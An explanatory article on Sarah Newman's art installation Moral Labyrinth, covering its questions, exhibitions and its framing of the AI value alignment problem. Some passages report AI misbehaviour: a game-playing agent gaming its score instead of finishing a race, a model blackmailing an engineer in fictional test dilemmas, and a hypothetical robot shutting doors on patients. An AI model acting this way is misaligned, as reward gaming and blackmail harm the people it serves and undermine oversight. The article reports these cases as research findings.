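# Sarah Newman's Moral Labyrinth, an art installation about AI and human values

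## What the Moral Labyrinth is and how it works on a visitor

*Moral Labyrinth* is an interactive art installation by Sarah Newman, an artist and researcher at metaLAB, a group at Harvard University that does research by making art, design and software. Newman first showed it in Berlin in early 2018. Its best-known version is a floor labyrinth about five metres square, whose lines are made of questions about morality, people and machines. Visitors read the questions as they walk through it. The questions stem from the value alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system's goals match the values of the people it affects, though many address it only indirectly.

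### Newman and metaLAB

Newman has a bachelor's degree in philosophy from Washington University in St. Louis and a master of fine arts from the Rochester Institute of Technology. She is now a researcher at metaLAB and an assistant professor of education at Western Norway University, according to metaLAB's current biography, *Sarah Newman*. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), the Harvard internet research centre to which metaLAB belongs, still listed her as metaLAB's Director of Art and Education in July 2026.

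The literary scholar Jeffrey Schnapp founded metaLAB in 2011, according to Cannon and McDougall's *An Interdisciplinary Tangle*, a 2019 article in the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson*. In 2017 the group began a programme called AI + Art, which Newman led. In metaLAB's *AI + Art* (2019), a catalogue of the first two years, Newman wrote that the group used art to explore AI and did not use AI to generate art. However, one work in the catalogue, Matthew Battles's *Earth Measurer*, used machine learning to invent names for moths and butterflies that nobody has yet described. The floor labyrinth needs no computer.

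Newman gave two reasons for the programme that bear directly on the labyrinth. The first was that debates about AI took place among a small group of experts, away from the public. On its page for the programme, metaLAB also calls the ethical issues "matters of concern for all of society". The second reason was that some of the biggest questions in AI need long reflection, and academic fields that reward frequent publication leave little room for it. Newman argued that an artist, by contrast, can put a question to people before anyone has an answer.

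### One path in and the same path out

The floor version of the Moral Labyrinth is a square of ground, 5 by 5 metres, covered in sentences. (Cannon and McDougall, who saw the stencils for it, give a similar width of about sixteen feet.) The sentences mark the edges of a path, as lines of stone, turf or paint do in an ordinary labyrinth. The visitor enters at the opening, follows the winding path to the centre, reading along the way, and then walks the same path back out.

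A walker can get lost in a maze but not in a labyrinth. The encyclopedia article *Labyrinth Walking* distinguishes the two by their number of routes. A labyrinth is unicursal, meaning it has one entrance and one path, which doubles back many times before it reaches the middle. A maze is multicursal, so the walker has to choose between paths at many points and will probably meet wrong turns and dead ends. People walk labyrinths, unlike mazes, as a form of meditation. The Reverend Lauren Artress of Grace Cathedral, a modern advocate of the practice, described it as "trusting the path and surrendering to it" in an interview with Martinez for *Labyrinth*, a report for the American broadcaster PBS.

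In a statement to the Berkman Klein Center, Newman called the labyrinth ideal because a visitor can follow one path to the centre and back, "leaving where you began but having traversed an important space, philosophically".

The choice of a labyrinth over a maze is less obvious than she makes it sound, because a maze, with its forks and its mistakes that only show up later, more readily suggests moral life. But a maze has a correct way through, and looking for it would distract visitors from questions such as whether a tree can be moral. A labyrinth requires no navigating, and it doesn't suggest that the questions have a solution at the end. Because the way out is the way in, a visitor who finishes the walk also passes every question at least twice, the second time with all the others in mind.

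Some coverage missed the distinction between a labyrinth and a maze. *Imagine a world in which AI is in your home, at work*, a 2020 article in the Harvard Gazette, the university's official newspaper, twice called the work a "walkable maze". Many people use the two words as synonyms, but a reader who knew the work only from that article would wrongly picture visitors choosing their way among the questions.

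### The printed questions

Newman told Cannon and McDougall that the questions "are meandering through the whole space of morality". The ones on record fit that description, though they fall into loose groups.

Several of the questions are about machines. Both metaLAB's *Moral Labyrinth* (2019), an early project page, and Newman and Fjeld's *Moral Labyrinth*, written for We Robot, a conference on robots and the law, open with "Would you trust a robot trained on your behaviors?" Anyone who hesitates over this is probably hesitating about their own conduct, since the robot would only be copying them. Both texts also include "How will we know when a machine becomes sentient?", where "when" implies that one will. At the Ars Electronica festival in Linz, Austria, visitors could read "Would you take a robot as a slave?" on the floor, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘Error’ brings opportunity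 to metaLAB* (2018). The question about sentience makes this one harder, because a person who says yes on the ground that a robot is a tool is assuming they can tell a tool from something that can suffer.

Another question is about trust in devices people already own: "Do you trust the calculator on your phone?" It sounds like a joke, and most visitors will say they do. Arithmetic has right answers, anyone can check them by hand, and visitors have never caught the calculator making a mistake. These reasons don't easily apply to a program that gives advice on something people disagree about, where there may be no agreed answer to check it against.

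A third group of questions is about who or what can be moral, and how much different lives count. It includes "What does it mean to be moral?", "Is a tree moral?" and "Would you rather be a bug or a baby?" The last is hard to place, but it seems to belong here because the visitor has to rank two kinds of life and say by what measure, perhaps independence, length of life, or what the creature may become.

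Finally, some questions are about the limits of knowledge. On a paper panel from an earlier, hanging version of the work, Cannon and McDougall noticed the question "Are there some things we just cannot know?" A visitor who says yes might think back to the sentient machine and wonder whether a machine's sentience is one of those things.

The set of questions remained open to additions. In 2020, Newman ran an online workshop where people from several countries wrote new ones. The Harvard Gazette reported that some of these dealt with public health and social justice, both subjects of debate that year.

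### From a playful question to a serious one

In her statement to the Berkman Klein Center, Newman said she used "the form of Socratic dialogue", with questions that are often playful but have "more serious corollaries in the technological world". She left visitors to find these corollaries themselves, and the question about the tree is a good one to try.

A visitor asked "Is a tree moral?" will probably say no, because a tree doesn't choose anything. It gives shade and fruit and does very little harm, but it deserves no praise, because it has no idea of doing right and could not have done otherwise. By the same reasoning, a nursing robot built to lift patients gently and never lose its temper is not moral either, however well it behaves, and a "moral machine" would just be a safe one.

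Some visitors will dislike that result. They can say that good conduct is enough, but then the tree could fairly be called moral after all. Or they can say that the robot differs from the tree because it selects among possible actions. Then they have to explain what selecting means when someone else fixed the method of selection, and whether a human upbringing is so different. By this point the visitor has stopped thinking about the tree and is asking what people would want from a machine if they wanted it to have morals.

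Philosophers call this kind of questioning the elenchus. Course notes from the University of Vermont describe it as a way to test whether one of a person's beliefs is consistent with the others, using an example from Plato's *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro holds that the pious is whatever the gods love, but he also believes that the gods quarrel and that some love what others hate. Together, these beliefs make the same act both pious and impious. Euthyphro gives up his definition and offers another, which fails in much the same way. In the *Meno*, a slave boy answers a geometry problem boldly but wrongly, and Socrates' questions lead him to admit that he doesn't know the answer. Socrates counts this as progress because the boy no longer thinks he knows.

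The tree question can go the same way, but Socrates builds each question from the previous answer, which a sentence in chalk or vinyl can't do. A visitor can think "no, obviously" and walk on unchallenged. The floor version works as a dialogue only if the visitor takes both parts or has a companion to argue with.

### The digital labyrinth

Newman's laptop version, which metaLAB calls the "digital" labyrinth, has some features the floor version lacks. metaLAB's *Error* (2018), the group's announcement for the Linz festival, describes it most fully. The visitor answers a question on the screen, and the program follows up with another that depends on the answer, so two people who disagree about the first question may get different second ones. At the end, the visitor receives a printout of a question or an image to take away.

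The Harvard Gazette, reporting after the festival, gave a slightly different account. It said the laptop posed "a series of related questions", without mentioning that they depended on the visitor's answers, and that an algorithm then generated a question, which the visitor could keep as a small print. It mentioned no images. The difference over the questions matters more, because follow-ups that depend on the answers would make the exchange roughly Socratic, while a fixed series would be closer to the floor version on a screen.

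metaLAB's account is probably the better guide to what Newman intended. On its project page, metaLAB's *Moral Labyrinth*, the group calls the digital part "individualized", which fits questions that respond to the visitor. But the group wrote its announcement before the festival opened, and the Gazette wrote afterwards, so Newman may have simplified the program in between, or the reporter may have simplified the description. Ars Electronica's *Error* (2018), the festival's own text, is no help on this point: it says only that the work included an "interactive website", and it credits Nikhil Dharmaraj as an artist alongside Newman. Neither metaLAB nor the Gazette explains how the program chose a question or composed the printout.

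If metaLAB is right, the name "Moral Labyrinth" does not strictly fit the laptop conversation, which branches according to the visitor's answers. A labyrinth in the strict sense has a single path, so the laptop is the part of the work most like a maze, though presumably one without dead ends.

Newman had used a computer and a printer before, in *The Future of Secrets*, which she made with Jessica Yurkofsky and Rachel Kalmar. Visitors to that installation type in a secret and receive a printout of a stranger's secret. The digital labyrinth also takes input from the visitor, but according to both accounts, it can respond with a question.

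### "You're not supposed to answer"

In 2019, Newman told Cannon and McDougall, "You're not supposed to answer" the questions. She said they have no right or wrong answers and are meant to get people thinking and "maybe lead you down a path". But metaLAB had said in its announcement that the work operates by having people answer a series of questions, and that their answers reveal conflicts among their own values. The Gazette's description was nearly identical, which suggests that its reporter took the line from the announcement and that the two hardly count as separate sources.

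The problem remains in part even if visitors are meant to answer at the laptop but not on the floor, because metaLAB's sentence about answering covers the whole installation, including the floor. Newman may not have had the laptop in mind, though, since she was standing over a paper panel when she made the remark.

Newman calls the questions both "rhetorical" and Socratic, and the two descriptions are in tension. People who ask rhetorical questions don't expect a reply, but Socrates insisted on one because he needed Euthyphro's definition in order to have something to test. The tree also requires replies, since a visitor who declines to say yes or no never reaches the nursing robot.

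Newman was probably ruling out the kind of answer that a person gives to a survey or an exam and then stops thinking about. The work would hardly work without provisional answers, which visitors try out and find inadequate. On the floor, visitors answer only in their heads, so nobody else can tell whether they answered at all. At the laptop, they have to commit to an answer before the next question appears.

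## What the work says about the value alignment problem

### Goals that developers build in and goals that form later

In its text on the work for the Linz festival, Ars Electronica (2018) defined the value alignment problem as the challenge of making the goals of AI systems match "the values of the society they serve". The definition covers both the goals developers embed in a system and any secondary goals the system forms afterwards. For example, a hospital might tell a robot to deliver medicines quickly, which makes speed the embedded goal. If the robot learns that empty corridors make it faster and starts shutting doors on patients, it has formed a secondary goal that nobody chose, which is to keep the corridors empty.

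Roboticists already build systems that form goals. *Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) describes some that break an assigned task into their own sub-goals, and others that keep finding new goals in order to learn as much as possible.

Ars Electronica defines alignment by society's values rather than those of the user or developer. This makes the problem harder, because a society has no single set of values to copy. Ars Electronica acknowledged this when it wrote that "there is no dictionary" for values that people hold vaguely.

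Researchers don't agree on a definition of value alignment either. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found the definitions diverse and often shallow. Some researchers define it as matching a machine's objective function (the quantity it is meant to maximise) to a person's. Others state a broad aim with little direction for reaching it, as Ars Electronica's definition does.

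Newman and Fjeld's exhibition text doesn't use the term "value alignment problem". But metaLAB's *MozFest*, the group's notice for a festival in London, does, so Ars Electronica was not alone in framing the work this way.

### The argument of the exhibition text

Newman and Fjeld begin with machines that can act on their own. They write that people will need to "program them with certain 'values'". They don't say why, but one reason is that a machine acting without supervision will meet situations its instructions don't cover, and it needs some basis for choosing what to do.

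They then argue that people do not agree on what they value, "across cultures, across individuals, even within ourselves". Disagreement between cultures or individuals raises the question of whose values a machine should have. Conflict within one person is a separate difficulty, because it would remain even if the machine had only one owner and affected nobody else.

Newman and Fjeld then observe that people often act against what they say they value, and they end the argument by asking, "should these systems learn from what we say or what we do?" The choice is between people's stated values and their revealed preferences, an economics term for what their choices suggest they want. The printed question about trusting a robot trained on the visitor's own behaviour is a version of the same problem.

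Developers can't avoid the problem by using their own values. *Navigating the Moral Labyrinth*, metaLAB's notice for a talk by Newman at the Harvard Kennedy School, describes the humans who create AI systems as "inconsistent and imperfect moral agents".

Newman and Fjeld then ask whether people can use this moment to become "more honest, humble, and compassionate". They suggest that people could narrow the gap between their words and deeds by changing themselves, whereas an engineer would probably treat that gap as a fault in the data.

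### An invented example: five takeaways a week

Imagine a woman who tells her AI household assistant that she wants to eat well. She orders takeaway on the five working nights of each week and cooks on the other two. (The woman and all the numbers here are invented.)

An assistant trained on her statements would plan seven home-cooked dinners and buy the groceries. If her habits didn't change, she would throw away the ingredients for five of them. The assistant would also have to guess what "eat well" means, since some takeaways are healthy and many people use the phrase to mean food that tastes good.

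An assistant trained on her choices would learn that she orders takeaway five nights in seven. If it ignored the day of the week and always picked her likelier choice, it would order takeaway every night, including the two when she cooks. A better version would learn which nights she orders and reproduce her week perfectly, including anything about it she wishes were different.

Even if we could predict perfectly when she orders takeaway, we wouldn't know why. Suppose a home-cooked dinner is worth 10 points to her and a takeaway 6, but the effort of cooking takes away 7 points after work and 2 at the weekend. Takeaway is then better on a work night (6 points against 3), and cooking is better at the weekend (8 against 6).

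Suppose instead that cooking takes her no effort, but a home-cooked dinner is worth only 3 points to her. At weekends her friends come round, and feeding them adds 5. The totals are again 3 and 8, so her takeaway orders are the same, but she wants something different. If the assistant took over the chopping and cut the weekday effort to 2 points, a woman who finds cooking tiring would start cooking every night, while one who cooks only for her friends would keep ordering takeaway.

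Many different sets of goals would make the same behaviour the best choice, so an observer can't infer a person's goals from their behaviour without making assumptions about how rational the person is. Gabriel (2020) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell call this problem degeneracy.

Her statement helps a little, but it doesn't settle the matter. She may have said she wants to eat well because people are supposed to want that. Or she may value both her health and her evenings and never have decided which matters more, in which case there is no ranking for either assistant to discover.

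### Other things a machine could follow

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes six things that a system could align with. The table applies them to the woman in the example.

| What the assistant follows | What it might do for her | A difficulty that Gabriel raises |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions: what she tells it to do | Order exactly what she asks for | Literal obedience can miss the point, as King Midas found when everything he touched turned to gold |
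| Expressed intentions: what she means it to do | Work out what she meant by "eat well" | She may be misinformed, or may intend harm |
| Revealed preferences: what her behaviour suggests she prefers | Order takeaway on the five working nights | People choose things that harm them, and people with few opportunities learn to want less |
| Informed (or ideal) preferences: what she would want if she were rational and informed | Plan the dinners she would choose if she knew all their effects | A rational, informed person can still want something harmful |
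| Interests: what is good for her | Plan the healthiest week she can manage | Something can be in her interest without her being entitled to it |
| Values: what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | Weigh her health and freedom against the claims of others, such as animals | Somebody has to choose the values |

Newman and Fjeld's "what we say" could mean our instructions, our intentions or our stated values, which can differ. Their "what we do" is revealed preference. Gabriel's answer to their question is that neither is enough. Studying what people do or believe can't by itself show what they ought to do, because they can be mistaken in both. Having a machine learn from good examples doesn't help either, because someone still has to decide whose conduct counts as good and whether to leave out the behaviour of plainly unethical people.

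Gabriel prefers to align AI with principles, partly because principles can accommodate the other options. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for instance, leaves people free to act as they wish unless they would harm someone else. An assistant that followed it would let the woman order her takeaway.

Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, doubt that people have a finished set of values that can be collected from what they say or do. They argue that context and experience shape people's values, and that users should help correct a system as conflicts come up. They held four workshops with 12 participants on using language models as research assistants. They asked participants to spend the two weeks beforehand keeping a diary of model responses that didn't fit the situation. In the workshops, participants identified the values at risk and designed ways to act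 on them, such as maps and sliders. Some preferred not to engage with the system at all.

Arzberger and colleagues recruited participants through their own academic networks, so the results are better evidence of what participation could look like than of what most users want. Participants experienced misalignment less as an abstract ethical violation than as a surprising response or a breakdown in a task. The labyrinth starts with abstract questions, so someone who has thought hard about them might still miss misalignment when it occurs in an ordinary task.

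### Deciding despite disagreement

Newman and Fjeld present moral disagreement as an obstacle but don't suggest how to address it. Gabriel thinks it is possible to go further. He argues that the task is to find fair principles for AI that people can accept for their own different reasons, rather than to discover the true moral theory and build it into machines. Reasonable people would still reject that theory, he says, and its supporters would be imposing it on them.

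He considers several ways of finding them. One is to look to human rights, since people from many traditions endorse them. But lawyers and philosophers developed human rights mainly to govern how states treat individuals, and it's not obvious what those rights require of a machine.

Another approach comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks such people would probably insist that AI be safe. More tentatively, he suggests they would want opportunities for human control and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose.

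Societies could also combine individual views, as in a vote, but disagreement "within ourselves" can leave a person with no first choice to contribute. For example, someone might prefer cooking to takeaway, takeaway to skipping dinner, and skipping dinner to cooking. Theorists of collective choice have proved that even when everyone's preferences are consistent, every rule for combining them into one ranking violates some mild condition of reasonableness.

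There are signs of agreement, but the agreement may be shallow. Gabriel cites an analysis of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed substantially over what those principles mean. Corporations and private industry wrote the largest share of the documents, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia had little part in them.

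Van Lier and colleagues are more pessimistic and argue that full alignment is impossible in theory as well as in practice. They give four reasons: whoever chooses the values may not represent everyone, the choice may leave out something important, values change over time, and engineers may fail to convey the values' full complexity to the machine.

Most of these problems might happen, but that doesn't prove that something must go wrong. The argument is strongest where people make incompatible demands of the same action, because then no action can satisfy everyone. This part of the argument follows directly from Newman and Fjeld's premise that people disagree.

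Van Lier and colleagues compare the designer's task to building a playground. A builder can't guarantee that no child will fall, but can limit the height of the fall and put something soft underneath. Similarly, they would accept some misalignment if the remaining risk of harm is limited, justified and open to reassessment. People would still disagree, however, about which risks are acceptable.

### Which values, and how to make a machine hold them

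Gabriel divides alignment into a normative part (which values to give a machine and who decides) and a technical part (how to make the machine reliably act on those values). *Moral Labyrinth* addresses only the normative part.

An experiment with the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* shows how much this omits. Researchers trained a program to maximise its score in the game, and it went round in circles collecting points without finishing the race. Everyone wanted the boat to finish, so the failure came from a score that measured this aim poorly, rather than from moral disagreement. Secondary goals can cause the same kind of problem, so the Ars Electronica definition covers a technical difficulty that is missing from the exhibition text.

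Gabriel doubts that engineers can solve the technical part first and then load in whatever values they like. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, suits moral theories that tell people to maximise something, such as happiness. It is less clear how to use it to teach respect for rights, which forbid some actions however much good they would do. The choice of method may therefore limit the choice of values, and a public that discusses only the values could find that engineers have already narrowed the options.

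### Programming values and training them

In 2018 Newman and Fjeld wrote of the need to "program" machines with values. Developers in 2026 work less directly, describing the conduct they want in ordinary language, training a model towards it, and testing how far the training has worked.

OpenAI calls its description the Model Spec. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models must understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The reason for Newman and Fjeld's first step is similar.

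OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Developers who build on the models direct them within those boundaries, and users direct them within the limits set by both OpenAI and the developers. Writing the values down doesn't guarantee that the models will follow them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

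*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports training experiments by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. An older model sometimes misbehaved in a set of fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, but the rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised people on their own dilemmas, worked equally well.

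So the models learned better from examples that gave reasons than from examples of good conduct alone. This doesn't settle whether machines should learn from what people say or what they do, because the examples came from a model and not from the public. But the experiments do suggest that fiction is another source of values, one the exhibition text leaves out. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model learned its idea of how an AI behaves from science fiction. In another experiment, they trained a model on stories about admirable AIs together with documents about Anthropic's written principles, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

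Newman and Fjeld put quotation marks around "values". With hindsight, "program" needed them more.

### Newman's view of the risks

Newman told the Harvard Gazette in 2020 that she does not consider herself an alarmist. She was most troubled that machine-learning models reproduce the biases of society and history. These models learn from what people do. One trained on an employer's past hiring decisions, for example, may learn to prefer the kind of people the employer has always hired, whatever the employer now says about fairness. Gabriel similarly worries that a system guided by people's preferences could act on data that "reflects entrenched discrimination".

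Newman also expected societies to respond to new risks as they appear. She compared these risks to those of electricity, which was dangerous and unregulated until people realised that they couldn't string bare wires everywhere. The comparison works less well for risks that involve values, because people who disagree about values may not agree that a system has gone wrong, whereas everyone can agree that a bare wire is dangerous.

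Newman called it "borderline dangerous" to leave historians, philosophers, ethicists and artists out of the discussion. In her overview for the 2019 catalogue, she also argued for involving artists because art can show people their own habits of mind, including the stories they tell about systems they don't understand. She thought these habits led developers to overreach or misuse the technology.

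A sceptic can reply that raising questions doesn't align anything. Reflecting on the questions on the floor would not have made the boat in *CoastRunners* finish the race. Ars Electronica somewhat invited this objection by writing that "the answer lies in reflection and engagement", although it then called the work only a step towards addressing the problem.

Newman defends the work by saying that art can keep questions open when they have no simple answer, which is also one of her reasons for the whole AI + Art programme. The Gazette added that people exploring an artwork feel freer to ask questions that start from a feeling or an assumption. This is a fair defence of the work as a way of thinking about which values machines should have, since no experiment could settle that. The work doesn't help with the technical part of the alignment problem, and Newman doesn't claim that it does.

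A developer can't leave even the choice of values open forever, because a company that releases a model has to train it to behave in some way. The floor labyrinth has no way to pass on what its visitors conclude. But OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance in its new Spec, and a visitor who had argued through the labyrinth's questions might have a response to send.

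## Where it was shown and how people responded

Newman changed the material of the *Moral Labyrinth* almost every time she showed it. She presented the questions first on panels on a gallery wall, then on the floor, then in coloured chalk on a bicycle path, and finally as pieces of a miniature for conference delegates. metaLAB's 2019 catalogue lists five showings, all between January 2018 and April 2019.

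| Date | Place | Form and material | What visitors could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to February 2018 | Rainbow Unicorn, Berlin | Ten-foot red paper panels on a wall | Read the questions |
| 6 to 10 September 2018 | Ars Electronica festival, Linz | Floor labyrinth (material not on record) and a laptop | Walk the path, or answer questions on screen and keep a printout |
| October 2018 | MozFest, Ravensbourne University, London | Floor labyrinth (material not on record) | Walk the path |
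| 2018, probably late autumn | Somerville Community Path, Massachusetts | Blue and yellow spray chalk through laser-cut stencils | Stop and read, or walk, on the way past |
| 11 to 13 April 2019 | We Robot conference, University of Miami | A miniature labyrinth in pieces | Take a piece and talk to people who had others |

Cannon and McDougall also list sticky vinyl and baking powder among Newman's materials but don't say where she used them. It was probably on the floors in Linz and London.

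### From a gallery wall to a conference handout

In Berlin, the work hung in *Machine Experience II*, a group show of metaLAB projects. The show was part of Vorspiel, a programme of events linked to Transmediale, the city's festival of digital art and culture. The labyrinth took up five panels, which visitors could read. The first version they could walk, following a path to the centre and back, was shown later in Linz.

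The work was shown at the Ars Electronica festival in Linz because Eveline Wandl-Vogt of the Austrian Academy of Sciences had space there and asked metaLAB to share it. It was Harvard's first time at the festival, according to the Harvard Gazette. The Academy provided money and practical help, according to metaLAB's announcement, and the US embassy in Austria also supported the exhibit. The labyrinth was in PostCity, an abandoned postal building with spiral mail chutes that people could slide down. Next to the labyrinth was metaLAB's *Invasive Spirits*, where visitors could sniff fermenting samples and make up names for the smells.

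Ars Electronica listed *Moral Labyrinth* fourth among a set of "food culture experiments", in a joint exhibit by Wandl-Vogt and her colleagues titled *the postdictionary as a living experience*. The title probably explains the complaint in the festival's text on the labyrinth that there is no dictionary for human values. The setting may have attracted visitors who came for the food and had no particular interest in AI.

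The Gazette estimated that 100,000 people attended the festival over five days at 14 venues across the city, but no count of the labyrinth's own visitors is on record. The festival credited Nikhil Dharmaraj as an artist, while metaLAB's catalogue lists Dharmaraj only under "project support".

The London showing was metaLAB's first appearance at MozFest, the annual festival run by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In its notice, metaLAB mentions a walking installation but not a laptop. It also repeats Mozilla's description of the previous year's crowd as 2,500 activists, coders, journalists and educators from 50 countries. People like these had probably already thought about technology and ethics.

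Newman stencilled the questions onto the ground near Lowell Street on the Somerville Community Path, a route for walkers and cyclists just outside Boston, using spray. The Somerville Arts Council supported the showing, and the firm Black Cat Labs did the laser cutting, according to metaLAB's project page. The page gives no date for the showing. The table lists it as late autumn because the catalogue, which seems to run from newest to oldest, places Somerville just after London. The Berkman Klein Center probably meant this path when it wrote that Newman had installed the work in "Boston".

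Of the five showings, the one in Somerville best fits Newman's wish to take the debate about AI beyond a small group of experts, because nobody there had bought a ticket or registered. Its audience is also the least documented. Nobody seems to have recorded who stopped, who rode over the questions, or how long the chalk lasted.

The Miami showing, by contrast, was for specialists in robots and the law. metaLAB's *Moral Labyrinth at WeRobot Miami* (2019) gives the dates. Newman made the miniature with Jessica Yurkofsky of metaLAB and Jessica Fjeld, a member of the Berkman Klein community who worked on human rights and AI. Newman and Fjeld described the pieces as an invitation to engage "with the work and with each other". Someone holding a single piece has only a fragment of the text and no path to follow, so they have to find people with other pieces to see more of the labyrinth. The miniature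 makes little sense without a companion to argue with, whereas visitors can walk the floor version alone.

Newman used the idea again in a talk at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights on 13 May 2019. metaLAB promised a small fragment of the labyrinth to everyone who attended in person. Two weeks earlier, she and her colleague Kim Albrecht had spoken at the Berkman Klein Center about the philosophy behind their work (Albrecht, 2019, *Labyrinths of Morality & Machines of Distinction*).

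metaLAB's catalogue names other funders as well, including the Harvard Provostial Fund and several MIT arts grants. They paid for the AI + Art programme as a whole, and metaLAB doesn't say how much of their money, if any, went to the labyrinth.

### From showing questions to collecting them

In their exhibition text, Newman and Fjeld ask, "What new questions will arise for us after walking the labyrinth?" Visitors to the first five showings apparently had nowhere to leave their questions. Visitors could do so on 14 June 2019 at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology held that year in Tunis. Newman led a workshop there with Mindy Seu, a Berkman Klein fellow, and Jie Qi, an affiliate of the centre.

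The Berkman Klein Center's *Your Guide to BKC @ RightsCon 2019* (2019) describes the plan for a 75-minute session. The group would discuss morality across cultures, do creative exercises to come up with questions, and arrange the questions into a labyrinth. It would include every participant's voice, in as many languages as possible, and everyone would take a labyrinth home. The discussion alone could have filled the 75 minutes.

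The Berkman Klein Center's *Berkman Klein team launches Moral Labyrinth website* reports that the team carried out at least part of the plan by publishing the results online, including a wall-sized mural. It doesn't give the number of participants or the languages they wrote in, or mention whether anyone took a labyrinth home.

The recorded questions from the earlier showings are all in English, although the exhibition text stresses that people disagree about values "across cultures". Translation would only partly fix this, because the choice of questions also reflects where their author comes from. "Is a tree moral?" sounds playful to most people at a technology festival, but it might not to someone who grew up near a sacred grove. A workshop where people write their own questions addresses this better than translating the questions on the floor would.

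On the new website, anyone in the world could submit a moral question, under their own name or anonymously. Anonymity probably helps, since the questions that trouble people most are often ones they wouldn't want to ask in public. The site took only questions, but these can also show what people are worried about, as those from the 2020 workshop did. There is no record of how many people submitted questions or whether anyone selected among them.

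Newman planned another workshop for spring 2020 to write the next round of questions with other people, and the pandemic forced it online. She told the Harvard Gazette that the event filled up, and she thought it drew a wider range of participants than a meeting in one room would have. The Gazette doesn't give the number of participants or name their countries.

It was one of several workshops that metaLAB adapted at the time. metaLAB's *Workshops* page describes an April 2020 trial in a Harvard course on economic justice, for which students built something from materials they collected wherever they were quarantining. The page doesn't mention the labyrinth event, so it's unclear whether the two had the same format.

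### The virtual labyrinth and its stencils

Moving the workshop online also changed the artwork. By December 2020, Newman was planning a three-dimensional virtual labyrinth that people could visit online. Once it was complete, anyone would be able to print it as a stencil and use it with chalk to make public art where they lived. Newman, who had sprayed the Somerville labyrinth herself, told the Gazette she hoped there would be "a lot of labyrinths."

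The only sign that a virtual version appeared is *Homage to a Future Self Indiana Wesleyan Art Gallery* (2022), a copy of Newman's CV on an unrelated blog. Someone, or more likely some software, has replaced many of the words with supposed synonyms, such as "Boyfriend" of the Berkman Klein Center where the original surely had "Fellow". The copy lists *Moral Labyrinth 2020* among her exhibitions, as a virtual work with the designer Jenny Fan, supported by Northeastern University's law school.

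The CV's entry for the virtual labyrinth is plausible despite the entries around it. Northeastern Law's *CLIC ART Artist-in-Residence Distinguished Lecture with Sarah Newman* (2020) confirms that Newman was the first artist-in-residence at the school's Center for Law, Innovation and Creativity. The CV also marks a 2021 exhibition in Munich as "forthcoming" but not the virtual labyrinth, which suggests that Newman believed the labyrinth had taken place.

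But the Gazette described the three-dimensional version as incomplete in December 2020. Newman may have finished it later that month, or the CV may refer to the online workshop or a simpler version. There is no known record of a finished three-dimensional labyrinth, of printable stencils, or of anyone using them.

It is also unclear whether the website still works or accepts questions. metaLAB's project page still linked to it in August 2026, but links often stay up after a site has gone offline, and the site doesn't readily turn up in web searches.

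There is also no record of a physical showing after Miami. metaLAB's project page lists nothing later than Somerville, but the page leaves out Miami too, so it is weak evidence that the showings stopped. In June 2019 the group said it had exhibitions or invitations through the end of 2020, at places including Northeastern's law school and the MuseumsQuartier in Vienna, but it didn't specify which works it would send. The pandemic then disrupted the installations metaLAB had planned for the spring and summer of 2020, some of which may have been labyrinths.

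Newman has since moved towards education. Her current metaLAB biography describes the AI Pedagogy Project, which she founded to help teachers use AI thoughtfully and which has reached more than 200,000 people since 2023. The biography doesn't mention the labyrinth.

### What visitors and supporters said

Nicoleta Tudor, a visitor from Romania who walked the labyrinth in Linz, told the Gazette that it was "an experience I will take with me for a long time" and that it had led her to question her own values. She also praised the festival for using art and technology to start conversations.

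Newman wanted visitors to question their own values, so the work seems to have succeeded for Tudor, at least that day. But Tudor was speaking just after the walk, and "for a long time" was a prediction. She didn't say which value she had questioned or which question had prompted her. The Gazette quotes no other ordinary visitor to the labyrinth, and a reporter who can quote only one visitor is unlikely to choose someone who was indifferent.

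Trevor Traina, then the US ambassador to Austria, called the labyrinth a "transcendent experience". His embassy had supported the exhibit, so he was unlikely to criticize it, but the remark shows that he visited and was willing to praise the work in public. His description fits a meditative walk better than a Socratic one, since Socrates' questioning often irritated people.

Cannon and McDougall, the student reporters from the *Crimson*, had no such tie to the exhibit. They visited Newman's unheated basement studio, where part of the labyrinth lay folded up in boxes, and described her materials in more detail than anyone else has. They wrote that the work aims to be intellectually provocative and accessible to an ordinary viewer, but they didn't describe walking a finished labyrinth or interview anyone who had. The closest they came to giving their own response was to remark that one question,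 about whether some things are unknowable, stood out.

In its catalogue, metaLAB described the public response to its AI + Art work as "enthusiastic". This may well be true, but it is weak evidence of how people responded to Moral Labyrinth, because the description covers ten projects and more than 45 exhibitions, only five of them of the labyrinth. metaLAB gave no survey or attendance figures, and it used the claim to argue for expanding the programme in a document that also asked for funding.

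metaLAB is equally positive about its workshops, where it calls the feedback "immensely positive". At the top of its workshops page is an unsigned comment from someone who had learned that "the questions themselves can be the practice". This is close to Newman's own view, and it would be a good response to the labyrinth if there were any sign that the person had taken part in one of the labyrinth workshops.

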